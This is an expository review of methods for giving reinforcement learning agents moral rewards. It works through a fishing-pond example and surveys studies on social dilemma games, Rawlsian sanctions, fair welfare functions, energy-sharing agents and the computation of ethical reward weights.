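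*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) proposes a method meant to let designers concentrate on the agent's task instead of listing ethical rules. It assumes that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever goal people are pursuing, and combines a policy taken from people with the one the agent learns for its task. The method depends on this assumption, so an agent that copied the fishers on an overfished lake would learn to overfish.

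The designer could also avoid listing wrongs by dropping both penalties and rewarding the agent for both fishers' total catch, minus 0.5 for a chase. Sharing would then bring 2 a step, worth 3.33 at γ = 0.4, compared with 3 for emptying the pond and 2.5 for driving the neighbour off, so this single reward discourages both wrongs. But it discourages exclusion only because of the 0.5 deduction. Without that, two fish for the agent and none for the neighbour would give the same total as one each, and the agent would have no reason to share. Stealing from the basket also leaves the total unchanged, so this reward does not discourage it.

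### Five moral rewards in three games

A designer thus has to choose between quite different moral rewards, and there is little published evidence on how they compare. Vishwanath and colleagues found that researchers usually test an ethical agent against one with no ethics, and seldom against one built on another ethical theory. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) is an exception. In that study, agents with five different moral rewards and a selfish one played against one another in three games. In each game, two players repeatedly and simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect.

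| Game | Both cooperate | One defects (defector, cooperator) | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4, 4 | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 5, 5 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The games differ in what tempts a player to defect. In the Volunteer's Dilemma it is greed, since a player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 instead of 4. In the Stag Hunt it is fear, since a player who cooperates alone gets only 1. The Prisoner's Dilemma involves both.

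All agents used tabular Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01. The state was the pair of moves from the previous round, so each agent needed eight Q-values, two for each of four states. Every Q-value started at 0. The exploration rate fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the 10,000 rounds of a run, so the agents began by moving entirely at random and ended by always choosing the move with the higher Q-value. Tennant and colleagues ran each pairing 100 times.

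The selfish agent's reward was its own payoff in the game. The moral agents learned from a moral reward instead. If x is the agent's payoff in a round and y its partner's, the five rewards are:

- Utilitarian: x + y
- Deontological (duty-based): −5 if the agent defects after its partner cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise
- Equality: 1 − |x − y| / (x + y)
- Kindness: 5 if the agent cooperates, and 0 otherwise
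- Mixed: β times the equality reward, plus (1 − β) times a kindness bonus if the agent cooperates

In the mixed reward, β is a weight between 0 and 1, which Tennant and colleagues set to 0.5 in their main experiments. They also rescaled the kindness bonus to fit the range of the equality reward. They chose 5 for the other two rewards because it is close to the highest payoff in the games. The equality reward is a two-player version of the Gini measure. Unlike the version Perolat and colleagues used, it falls to 0 when one player takes everything.

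Four of these rewards depend only on the current round. Their values in the Prisoner's Dilemma largely explain how the agents behaved. These values assume a kindness bonus of 1 in the mixed reward.

| Agent's move, partner's move | Payoffs (agent, partner) | Utilitarian | Equality | Kindness | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1, 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.7 |
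| Defect, cooperate | 4, 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Defect, defect | 2, 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

### Who cooperated and who was exploited

By the end of training, the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents never defected on anyone in any of the three games, so any two of them cooperated in every run. All four rewards therefore met the modest standard of teaching agents not to harm a partner.

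The same agents could not protect themselves from exploitation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish agent learned to defect against everybody and exploited all four of them in 100 per cent of runs, getting 4 points a round while they got 1. The table shows why three of them kept cooperating. Whatever the partner does, cooperating brings a higher utilitarian, kindness or mixed reward than defecting. A utilitarian agent facing a defector, for example, gets a reward of 5 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. Under maximin, however, mutual defection is better than exploitation, because the worse-off player gets 2 points instead of 1.

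The deontological agent's reward punishes defection only after the partner has cooperated, so the agent has no reason to prefer either move against a persistent defector. When Tennant and colleagues tested it against a fixed opponent that always defects, it defected in about half the runs. This is hard to reconcile with its results against the selfish learner, which also ends up defecting unconditionally but exploited the deontological agent every time.

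Exploitation was less frequent in the other games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the selfish agent exploited the four cooperative agents in 56 to 57 per cent of runs. In the Stag Hunt, it exploited them in at most 43 per cent of runs and cooperated with them in more than 55 per cent. Tennant and colleagues attribute the improvement to the payoffs, since each of these games removes one of the two temptations.

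Incomplete learning is probably also part of the explanation. In up to 43 per cent of Stag Hunt runs, the selfish agent defected on a reliable cooperator and got 4 points when it could have had 5. It learned to cooperate against a fixed opponent that always cooperated. But a learning opponent begins by moving at random, and against random moves both actions average 3 points in the Stag Hunt and in the Volunteer's Dilemma. The selfish agent therefore could not tell from the early rounds which action was better. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting averages 3 points and cooperating 2, the selfish agent always ended up defecting.

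The exploration rate mattered more for some moral rewards than for others. Tennant and colleagues repeated the Prisoner's Dilemma with a constant exploration rate of 5 per cent and paired each agent with a copy of itself. The deontological and kindness agents still learned to cooperate. Pairs of utilitarian agents, and pairs of equality agents, ended in each of the four possible outcomes about a quarter of the time. Tennant and colleagues found that early experience had fixed their choices. A utilitarian agent always gets at least 4 points, so the first action it tries looks better than the untried one, whose Q-value is still 0. The kindness agent gets nothing for defecting and 5 for cooperating, so it cannot get stuck on defection in this way. In these games, agents learned more reliably from a reward for their own acts than from a reward for outcomes that also depended on the partner.

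The deontological and kindness agents also had an easier task than the agent at the pond. Their rewards ignored the game's payoffs, so they had no incentive to defect, whereas the pond agent weighs every penalty against fish. Their cooperation shows that Q-learning can find the behaviour a moral reward favours, but not how large that reward has to be when it competes with a task. Tennant and colleagues suggest rewards that mix selfish and moral aims as a topic for future work.

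### Why the equality reward produced less equality

The equality agent behaved differently from the other four. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it defected against the selfish agent in every run, which protected it from exploitation. When two equality agents met, both defected in half the runs. It mostly cooperated with the other moral agents, but exploited them in 15 to 20 per cent of runs. Tennant and colleagues found that in all three games it achieved less equality between the players than the other moral agents did, even though equality is what its reward measures.

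One cause is the reward, which is 1 whether both players get 3 or both get 2. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, it is the same for (1, 1) as for (4, 4). An equality agent therefore gains by matching its partner's move, whether that move is good or bad for the pair. Two such agents only need to make the same move, and they settled on mutual defection about half the time.

However, the equality scores fell because the equality agent exploited a cooperative partner in some runs. Mutual defection can't have lowered them, since it is perfectly equal. Exploitation is also a mistake under the agent's own reward, since defecting on a cooperator brings an equality reward of 0.4 and cooperating would have brought 1. Tennant and colleagues attribute the exploitation to slow convergence. When training stopped after 10,000 rounds, the equality agent was still defecting constantly in 9 per cent of the runs against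 a utilitarian partner and alternating between the two moves in another 11 per cent.

The early random play probably slowed the equality agent down. Against a partner that cooperates half the time, cooperating and defecting both bring an average equality reward of (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7. The agent can learn which action is better only once its partner becomes predictable, and by then it is exploring less. A utilitarian agent averages 5.5 for cooperating and 4.5 for defecting against the same partner, so it can learn to cooperate from the start.

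When Tennant and colleagues extended training to 50,000 rounds, the equality agent learned to cooperate in every run with the utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents. More training can therefore stop the equality agent from exploiting cooperative partners. But it gives two equality agents no reason to prefer payoffs of (3, 3) to (2, 2), because their reward is the same for both.

The poor results on equality also depend on the partner. Against a selfish opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equality agent and its opponent each ended with 2 points, while the other moral agents ended with 1 point and their opponents with 4. Mixing equality with kindness mostly removed the equality agent's protection from exploitation. With equal weights, the mixed agent behaved almost identically to the kindness agent and was just as easy to exploit. Only a weight above 0.8 on equality protected it,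 and it then behaved like a pure equality agent.

These pairings suggest that the effect of a moral reward depends on who else is learning, which matters even more in mixed populations. Abel and colleagues had listed agents with conflicting aims as an open problem. Here, even one selfish opponent meant that an agent rewarded for kindness was rewarded for being exploited.

### What two-player games leave out

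In all three games, the payoffs stay the same from the first round to the last, whatever the players do. Two agents that always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma still get 2 points each in round 10,000. At the pond, by contrast, two learners that both try to take everything get 1.5 fish each and nothing afterwards. The three games can therefore show whether a moral reward prevents harm to a partner, but not whether it prevents damage to a resource.

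A reward that works in such a game may fail once there is a stock to preserve. The utilitarian reward, which is the combined total, made agents cooperate throughout these experiments. At the pond, it gives an agent 3 for emptying the pond and 2 a step for sharing, so the agent's behaviour depends on its discount factor, γ. At γ = 0.3, sharing for ever is worth only 2.86, so the agent empties the pond. The equality reward is undefined once the pond is empty, because both fishers get nothing and the formula divides zero by zero.

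The kindness and deontological rewards also rely on each move having a moral label. In a matrix game, one of the two actions is cooperation. In the apple orchard of Perolat and colleagues, an agent moves, turns and fires a beam, and picking an apple may do no harm in a dense patch but ruin a sparse one. To reward kindness there, a designer would first have to decide which actions count as kind in which states.

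A two-player game also has no third parties, so nobody else can lose when the players cooperate. Suppose a third fisher arrives at the pond, which still replaces only two fish per step, and the first two keep taking one each. They preserve the stock, neither harms the other, and the equality reward computed between them stays at its maximum of 1, but the newcomer catches nothing.

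## Rewards for fair shares and for sparing the resource

A designer has to base the moral reward on what everyone in the group receives if it is to account for the third fisher at the pond. The reward might compare an agent's share with the others' shares, depend on how much the worst-off agent receives, or combine all the harvests into one score. Such rewards can also protect the resource, since nobody can harvest from a ruined pond, but this is usually only a side effect.

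### Guilt and envy

An early example is inequity aversion, which Edward Hughes and colleagues brought from behavioural economics to learning agents in 2018. An agent loses reward when others do better than it does, which corresponds to envy, and also when it does better than others, which corresponds to guilt. In a group of N agents, agent i receives

rᵢ − (v / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − (g / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

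where rᵢ is its own reward from the task, v is the weight on envy and g is the weight on guilt. Each e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older rewards count less. Without this smoothing, an agent would lose reward for every apple it picked while another agent was still walking to a tree.

With a guilt weight of 0.5 and γ = 0.4, and ignoring smoothing, the agent at the pond now gets 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 a step for driving the neighbour off, worth 1.25 in all. Emptying the pond brings 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and sharing is still worth 1.67, so sharing is the best option. One guilt term therefore replaces the two separate penalties that the agent needed before. But if both fishers are learners and they grab all three fish together, each gets 1.5, and there is no gap between them for the guilt term to penalise. The term penalises exclusion directly, but it penalises resource damage only when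 one agent gains more from the damage than the others.

Envy, by contrast, can lead an agent to close the gap by reducing the other agent's reward. In an apple-harvesting game like the one Perolat and colleagues used, Hughes and colleagues found that envious agents helped to preserve the apples by punishing those that took too many, so the resource again benefited through agents harming one another. Guilt was more useful in a second game, where an agent had to clean a river before apples would grow.

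Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the smoothing also has a disadvantage, because it makes the reward for an action depend on what everyone earned earlier. Picking the same apple in the same orchard can bring a high reward one day and a low one the next. An agent that cannot observe the running totals therefore loses Watkins and Dayan's guarantee, even if its neighbours never change their behaviour.

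### Helping the worst-off agent

A designer who follows maximin would ignore most of these gaps and consider only the agent with the least. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) built this idea into DQN agents called RAWL·E, after the philosopher John Rawls. They argue that agents that only copy existing behaviour may also copy injustice, so the standard should come from moral philosophy.

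Four agents forage on a grid that starts with 12 berries. An agent can move, eat a berry or throw one to another agent. Its health falls a little at every step and rises when it eats, and it dies if its health reaches zero. Woodgate and colleagues measure well-being as the number of days an agent has left to live, counting both its health and the berries in its bag.

After each action, a RAWL·E agent compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after. It adds 0.4 to its own reward if that minimum rose and subtracts 0.4 if it fell. In the published settings, a berry is worth ten days and each step uses up one day. Suppose the four agents have 90, 60, 50 and 30 days left. If the best-off agent throws a berry to the worst-off, the figures become 79, 59, 49 and 39, so the thrower gains 0.4. If it eats the berry instead, the minimum falls to 29 and the agent loses 0.4.

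The paper gives two versions of this penalty. In its formula, an agent loses 0.4 whenever the minimum falls, but in its account of the experiments, the agent loses 0.4 only if it could have raised the minimum and did something else. Since everyone's health declines anyway, the formula would penalise an agent with no berries for a fall it couldn't prevent.

The agents also receive ordinary rewards for eating, foraging and surviving. Woodgate and colleagues compared them with DQN agents that had no such sanction but already received 0.5 for throwing a berry. The researchers cut the RAWL·E agents' rewards for eating and foraging from 1.0 to 0.8 to avoid giving them a higher total. This gives the following immediate rewards in the example.

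| Action | Baseline agent | RAWL·E agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eat the berry | 1.0 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
| Throw it to the worst-off agent | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| Throw it to somebody else | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 |

The sanction makes helping the worst-off agent more rewarding than eating. But the cut from 1.0 to 0.8 also makes throwing more attractive relative to eating, so the comparison does not fully isolate the sanction's effect.

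Each RAWL·E agent also records its behaviour as if-then statements. A statement counts as a norm once 90 per cent of the agents share it, which in a group of four means all of them. One such norm was to throw a berry when the agent had high health, a medium number of berries and a neighbour with low well-being. The norms describe behaviour the agents had already learned, not rules coded by hand. In the published algorithm, the record does not affect which action an agent chooses.

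### Results in the allotments

Woodgate and colleagues tested the agents in two scenarios, running 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps in each. In the allotment scenario, each agent could harvest only on its own plot, and some plots grew more berries than others. The Gini index in the table is 0 at perfect equality, so lower values are better.

| Allotment scenario, average | Baseline | RAWL·E | Significant at p < 0.01 |
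|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Gini index of berries eaten | 0.14 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | Yes |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 | No |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | Yes |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 | No |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 | Yes |

Inequality fell by half or more, and the worst-off agent had about 50 per cent more days left. The group's total did not fall. Survival increased by less than one step, and Woodgate and colleagues class the size of this gain as negligible. The worst-off agent did not eat significantly more berries. Well-being includes the berries an agent is carrying, so some of the improvement may be uneaten food.

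In the other scenario, tall agents could reach only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. The pattern was similar, but most of the differences were smaller. Woodgate and colleagues report in their appendix that the Gini index of well-being fell from 0.12 to 0.07 and the lowest well-being rose from 5.81 to 7.69. Agents threw berries more often in both scenarios. In the allotments, they used the cooperative norms about 42 times on average, compared with 26 in the baseline group.

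The published settings do not fit these figures. An agent that starts with 5 units of health and loses 0.01 a step could live for 500 steps without eating, yet some groups died within 50. Its well-being would also be at least 450 days at the end, far above the 7 to 11 days reported for the worst-off agent. The experiments probably used other values or another scale. The mismatch doesn't undo the difference between the two groups, but it makes it hard to judge how much a few extra days helped an agent.

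The sanction covers more than harm in the sense used here. An agent that keeps its berries does not make a poor neighbour worse off, but the sanction still penalises it for failing to help. The designers built exclusion into the allotment map by confining each agent to its plot, and the agents learned to compensate by throwing berries over the boundary. The experiment therefore could not test whether the agents would have excluded one another themselves.

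Even the greediest group could not destroy the berry supply, because a new berry appeared somewhere on the grid whenever an agent ate one. At most, an agent could delay regrowth by hoarding berries without eating them. Woodgate and colleagues call the RAWL·E groups more sustainable, but they mean that the agents survived longer and had more total well-being.

The method also needs every agent to know how well all the others are doing. This is easy on a small grid, but fishers may have reasons to hide or understate their catches. And because the bonus depends on a rise in the minimum, agents might learn to let the minimum fall so that they can raise it again.

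### Combining several principles

Maximin does not always help the worst-off agent as much as it did in the allotments. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, compared several principles in another berry game, where each agent can collect only one colour of berry and some colours are more plentiful. A utilitarian agent gets a positive sanction when total well-being rises, a maximin agent when the lowest well-being rises, and an egalitarian agent when the sum of the agents' distances from average well-being falls. Their method, PriENE, uses the mean of these sanctions. If an action earns a positive sanction under two principles and a negative one under the other, the agent gets a third of the full positive sanction.

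Woodgate and Ajmeri ran each kind of group for 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps and counted the berries that agents had accumulated.

| Group | Lowest | Gini index | Total | Highest | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist (no sanction) | 2.06 | 0.43 | 69.12 | 35.48 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarian | 1.96 | 0.48 | 77.14 | 42.90 | 100.55 |
| Maximin | 2.09 | 0.42 | 79.51 | 37.95 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarian | 3.23 | 0.38 | 65.82 | 29.28 | 94.83 |
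| PriENE | 2.81 | 0.37 | 78.64 | 35.00 | 106.85 |

The maximin sanction raised the lowest individual total, the measure closest to its purpose, only from 2.06 to 2.09. It improved the group's total and survival much more. The egalitarian sanction helped the worst-off agent most, but it also lowered the best-off agent's total and left the group with fewer berries than the egoists had. PriENE ranked first or second on every measure except the highest individual total.

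The maximin result may be weak because the sanction depends only on the worst-off agent, while many actions affect other agents. An egalitarian sanction can depend on a change in any agent's position, so the learner gets useful feedback more often. Woodgate and Ajmeri do not test this explanation. They also describe the results as preliminary and report no significance tests, so the gap between 0.37 and 0.38 on the Gini index is weak evidence of a difference.

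In both berry games, the moral reward mainly concerns the distribution of what agents have already gathered.

### Sharing a power supply

*Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* describes a setting in which agents can also take too much in total. Households, offices and a school share the output of a small hydroelectric plant. Each building has a battery, produces a little energy of its own and can trade with the national grid, which uses more polluting sources. At every step, an agent receives 11 numbers, such as the hour, the available energy and its battery charge. It then sets six amounts, including how much to consume, buy and sell.

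An ordinary Q-table cannot handle this because the agent has to choose six amounts, and if each could take 1,001 values, two alone would give about a million combinations. The researchers therefore combined the table with self-organising maps, which are grids of units that learn to represent typical cases, and called the method QSOM. Each agent has a map of 144 typical situations and another of 9 typical actions, so its table needs only 144 × 9 = 1,296 Q-values.

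An agent makes and learns from a decision in the following steps:

1. It finds the typical situation closest to the 11 numbers it has received, and looks up that row of the table.
2. It picks one of the nine typical actions at random, favouring those with higher Q-values.
3. It changes the six amounts slightly at random and carries out the result.
4. If the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation is higher than the old Q-value, it moves the typical action towards the changed version.
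5. It updates the Q-value, makes smaller updates to the entries for similar situations and actions, and moves its map of situations towards what it has just observed.

For example, an agent might typically consume 0.5 of the maximum amount. If it happens to try 0.56 and does better than expected, its typical action shifts towards 0.56, so it can discover amounts that no designer listed.

A variant, QDSOM, uses a dynamic map, whose units move further when the agent meets something unfamiliar and barely move when a unit already fits. The researchers kept the learning rates constant in both methods. Shrinking rates, as in Watkins and Dayan's proof, would eventually leave an agent unable to adapt when people change their minds about what is ethical.

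### Equity and over-consumption

The researchers gave the agents several rewards. One was based on equity, measured as one minus the Hoover index, which is the share of the total that would have to change hands to make everyone equal. Each agent's reward was the group's equity minus what the equity would be if that agent were left out.

Suppose three households have comfort levels of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, where comfort measures how well their energy use meets their needs. Moving 0.3 from the first to the third would make all three equal. That is a sixth of the total of 1.8, so equity is 0.83. Without the third household, equity would be 0.90. The third household's reward is the difference, −0.07, so it is penalised even though it is the worst off, while the first, which has the most comfort, receives 0.

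This can still teach the right behaviour, because a learner responds to how its reward changes with its actions. If the first household reduces its comfort to 0.8, its reward rises to 0.01. If the third raises its comfort to 0.4, its reward rises from −0.07 to −0.04. But the third household can raise its comfort only if there is energy left.

The over-consumption reward likewise compares the group's energy use beyond what is available with what that excess would be without the agent. On its own, this reward can be trivially maximized by consuming nothing, so the researchers also combined it with a reward for the agent's own comfort. One version added the two, with weights of 0.8 for over-consumption and 0.2 for comfort, and another multiplied them. An agent that scores 0.9 on over-consumption and 0.1 on comfort gets 0.74 from the sum but only 0.09 from the product, so the product makes it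 much harder to do well by sacrificing one aim to the other.

The equity reward covers unfair shares and, to some extent, exclusion. The over-consumption reward comes closer to covering resource damage than anything in the berry games. Agents can use more energy than the plant supplies at a given step, but there is no stock to deplete, and the researchers describe no way for heavy use to reduce what the plant can generate later.

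### When the ethical reward changes

To imitate a shift in social values, the researchers changed the reward during training. For the first 2,000 steps, they rewarded agents only for limiting over-consumption. After that, they averaged this reward with one for equity. In a harder version, they added a comfort reward to the average after step 6,000.

The experiments used groups of 26 and 100 buildings, with energy needs that followed either an average day or a whole year. The comparison methods were DDPG, a neural-network method for choosing continuous amounts, and MADDPG, a version in which agents share data during training. Each result is an average over ten runs, and a score of 1 is close to ideal.

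| Score across the four settings | Over-consumption only | Two changes of reward |
|---|---|---|
| QSOM | 0.80–0.89 | 0.83–0.89 |
| QDSOM | 0.63–0.78 | 0.77–0.86 |
| DDPG | 0.68–0.90 | 0.71–0.82 |
| MADDPG | 0.33–0.52 | 0.62–0.72 |

With needs based on an average day, QSOM and DDPG did equally well when the reward stayed the same. When the reward changed twice, QSOM scored 0.07 to 0.09 higher than DDPG. This suggests that QSOM adapts better to change rather than learning better in general. QDSOM did worse than QSOM, even though its map was meant to help with sudden change.

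The scores average the whole run, including the steps before the first change, so they do not show how quickly agents adapted. A score can also rise without any new learning. Agents rewarded only for equity reached 0.99 or 1.00 with every method except MADDPG, so equity seems easy to achieve here. If agents were already treating one another roughly equally by step 2,000, adding equity to the average would have raised their scores immediately.

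The researchers had also tuned all four methods on the reward with two changes, using the smaller group over a whole year. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but it gives weaker evidence of how they would handle changes nobody has prepared for. The researchers acknowledge that QSOM's success might depend on special features of this power grid, the only environment where they tested it.

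### One score for the whole group

QSOM's designers had to choose weights for conflicting aims. Welfare functions balance total harvest against fair distribution more systematically, because they combine everyone's returns into one score. Recent work uses two families of these functions.

The first is α-fairness, which Xu and colleagues take from research on sharing network bandwidth. An agent with return x contributes x^(1−α)/(1 − α) to the score, or ln x when α = 1, a case called proportional fairness. Here α is a fairness parameter, not the learning rate. At α = 0, the score is the total return. As α grows, extra returns to well-off agents count for less, and in the limit only the worst-off agent matters.

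*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the generalised Gini function, which ranks the agents from worst-off to best-off. The function multiplies each agent's return by a weight that is largest for the worst-off agent and shrinks with each rank, then adds the results. Suppose three fishers can choose between three plans, and the Gini weights are 3, 2 and 1.

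| Catches under the plan | Total (α = 0) | Sum of logarithms (α = 1) | Generalised Gini | Lowest catch (α → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 1 | **15** | 3.69 | 21 | 1 |
| 6, 5, 3 | 14 | **4.50** | **25** | 3 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 4.16 | 24 | **4** |

The most unequal plan has the highest total, while the equal plan scores highest under maximin. The plan in between scores highest under the other two functions. Its total is one fish lower than that of the most unequal plan, but its lowest catch is 3 instead of 1. With weights of 3, 2.9 and 2.8, the most unequal plan would also score highest under the Gini function, so the designer makes a moral judgement by choosing the weights.

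Siddique and colleagues list three properties that a fair welfare function should have. A gain for one agent that leaves no other agent worse off should raise the score, swapping the agents' names should not affect it, and moving some return from a richer agent to a poorer one should raise it. The plain total lacks the last property. Under the Gini function, if the fisher with 10 gives one fish to the fisher with 1, the score rises from 21 to 23.

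The result also depends on whether the designer averages before or after applying the welfare function. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two fishers gets 10 fish and which gets none, so each expects 5 on average. With a weight of 2 on the smaller catch and 1 on the larger, the welfare of these expected catches is 2 × 5 + 5 = 15, the same as if they shared. But the welfare of the actual catches is always 2 × 0 + 10 = 10. Siddique and colleagues argue for averaging first, because averaging afterwards cannot guarantee fair treatment over the long run. That is reasonable when luck evens out and nobody suffers much from a bad round. In the tower that Chen and colleagues built, however, greedy agents on random floors averaged as much food as sharers and still risked starvation, so averaging first would give greed and sharing the same score if only food counted.

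### Teaching agents to maximise the score

An ordinary Q-learner has trouble with these functions because it adds up rewards one step at a time. If one fish is left over, the fair choice depends on who has caught less so far, and a state that describes only the pond doesn't include that information. Siddique and colleagues add the accumulated returns to the state, train a separate Q-network on them, and use it to adjust the action probabilities of an agent that has already learned its task. A designer can then change the fairness aim without retraining the original agent, provided each party's rewards are visible.

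Xu and colleagues instead train the agents for fairness from the start. They use a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly rather than deriving it from Q-values. In each update, they divide an agent's expected gain by its current expected return raised to the power α, after adding a small constant to keep the figures positive. If one agent expects a return of 10 and another expects 1, at α = 1 an extra fish for the poorer agent counts about ten times as much as one for the richer agent. The agents update their policies one after another, in small steps. Xu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the group's score never falls from one round of updates to the next.

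They also report that in two social-dilemma games, CleanUp and CommonHarvest, their agents earned more in total and shared the earnings more fairly than agents trained with the same method to maximise the total. However, the proof assumes that every agent pursues the same fair objective, which is a strong assumption for a fishery with independent owners.

In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) consider agents that care about themselves first. Each maximises the logarithm of its own payoff plus a weight times the logarithm of its partner's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Tennant and colleagues used, mutual cooperation brings 3 each, and a defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. Cooperation becomes stable once the weight reaches ln(4/3)/ln 3, or about 0.26. Without the logarithms, the weight would have to be 0.5, because 3 + 3 × 0.5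 equals 4 + 1 × 0.5. Logarithms make the partner's fall from 3 to 1 larger relative to the agent's rise from 3 to 4, so less altruism is enough.

Learners may not learn to cooperate even when cooperation is stable. With logarithms, mutual defection in this game also remains stable at every weight below 1, so two learners that begin by defecting may keep defecting.

### Fair shares and the fish

At the pond, the plain total is the same for exclusion as for sharing if the chase itself carries no penalty, whereas these functions score sharing higher. At γ = 0.9, with Gini weights of 2 and 1, sharing scores 30 and exclusion 20. Proportional fairness penalises exclusion more heavily. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, it rules out any plan that leaves a fisher with nothing, unless the designer adds a constant to soften the penalty, as Xu and colleagues do in their α-fair method.

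Whether the learners spare the fish still depends on how patient they are, as it did under the utilitarian reward. At γ = 0.3, two learners that strip the pond together get 1.5 each, compared with 1.43 each if they share. Each plan gives both learners the same return, so any welfare function that counts a gain for everybody as an improvement will rank stripping the pond higher. To make such impatient learners spare the fish, the designer would have to put a value on the fish left in the water.

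## The view that the environment can be designed to make ethical behaviour optimal

A designer who puts a value on the fish left in the water, or a penalty on taking them, still has to decide how large that value or penalty should be. At the pond, a penalty of 0.6 a step stopped the agent from chasing its neighbour away, but 0.4 would have failed. Rodríguez Soto (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* that designers can calculate how much weight the moral reward needs to make ethical behaviour the agent's best option, if they can describe the environment and say what counts as ethical in it.

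This doctoral thesis, which includes papers written with Maite Lopez-Sanchez and Juan A. Rodriguez-Aguilar, addresses shared environments whose designer may not control the agents in them. Other people may have built the agents and given them their own goals and learning methods, but the designer can still change what the environment rewards. This approach comes from mechanism design, the study of how to set incentives so that self-interested participants produce a chosen outcome. If ethical behaviour earns the most reward, even an agent with no interest in ethics will learn it, and ordinary Q-learning is enough.

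### From two rewards to one

The method begins with two rewards. The individual reward measures the agent's own task, such as catching fish. The ethical reward is −1 for each norm the agent breaks, plus a positive amount for praiseworthy acts that go beyond duty. Acts that are bad but permitted score 0. The agent receives the individual reward plus w times the ethical reward, and the designer must find the smallest weight w that makes ethical behaviour optimal.

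A policy counts as ethical if it never breaks a norm and earns as much praise as any policy could. It is *ethical-optimal* if it also earns the most individual reward of all the ethical policies. The algorithm finds the weight in five steps:

1. It finds every policy that is best for at least one weight, and records the policy's long-run individual value V₀ and ethical value Vₑ. This set is the *convex hull*.
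2. It picks the policy with the highest ethical value, which is the ethical-optimal one.
3. It picks the runner-up in ethical value, with values V₀′ and Vₑ′.
4. It computes the weight at which the two policies are worth the same, w = (V₀′ − V₀)/(Vₑ − Vₑ′).
5. It sets the weight slightly above that figure and gives the learner the weighted sum as its only reward.

The numerator is what the agent gives up by behaving ethically, and the denominator is the resulting improvement in its ethical score. The algorithm can ignore the remaining policies on the hull because the ethical-optimal policy overtakes them at lower weights. If the environment has several states, the ethical-optimal policy must outscore the others in every state.

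### The weight at the pond

Suppose the ethical reward at the pond is −1 for emptying it and −1 for each step in which the agent drives the neighbour off. At γ = 0.4, the three policies have these values:

| Policy | Individual value | Ethical value | Sum at w = 1 | Sum at w = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 1.67 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Drive the neighbour off, take two | 2.5 | −1.67 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
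| Take all three | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1.6 |

Sharing beats driving the neighbour off when 1 > 1.5 − w, which requires a weight w above 0.5. It beats emptying the pond when 1.67 > 3 − w, which requires a weight above 4/3. Both conditions hold only when w exceeds 4/3, so the agent still empties the pond at w = 1 but shares at w = 1.4.

The algorithm computes the same figure without including the chase. Once the loss from the chase is deducted, driving the neighbour off has a lower individual value and a lower ethical value than emptying the pond, so it is not the best policy at any weight and does not appear on the hull. The ethical reward also contains a moral judgement. Because the −1 for exclusion recurs at every step, permanent exclusion ranks as worse than destroying the pond. The algorithm uses that ranking as an input and computes only how much weight the ethical reward should have relative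 to the reward for fish.

### What the theorem guarantees

Rodríguez Soto's thesis proves that a sufficient weight always exists under two main conditions: the environment has finitely many states and actions, and at least one policy is ethical in the sense above. At any weight above the computed threshold, every policy that maximises the combined reward is then ethical-optimal.

Any unethical policy falls short of the best possible ethical value by some amount, so a large enough weight on ethical value makes it worse than an ethical policy. If we consider only policies that always choose the same action in the same state, there are finitely many, so the designer can choose one weight large enough to rule out every unethical policy. Some policy must still be the best, and it must therefore be ethical.

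The second condition can fail. Suppose the designer also praises the agent for giving two fish per step to a hungry stranger. The agent can catch that many only by driving off the neighbour or emptying the pond, so no policy can earn all the available praise without breaking a norm, and the theorem does not apply.

A weighted sum cannot express every priority, and some limits need a different treatment. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) acknowledge this but explain that it is not a problem here, because the aim is to reach the highest possible ethical value rather than a compromise between ethics and the task. A policy that reaches this value would be best if only the ethical reward counted, so it must also be best under some weight.

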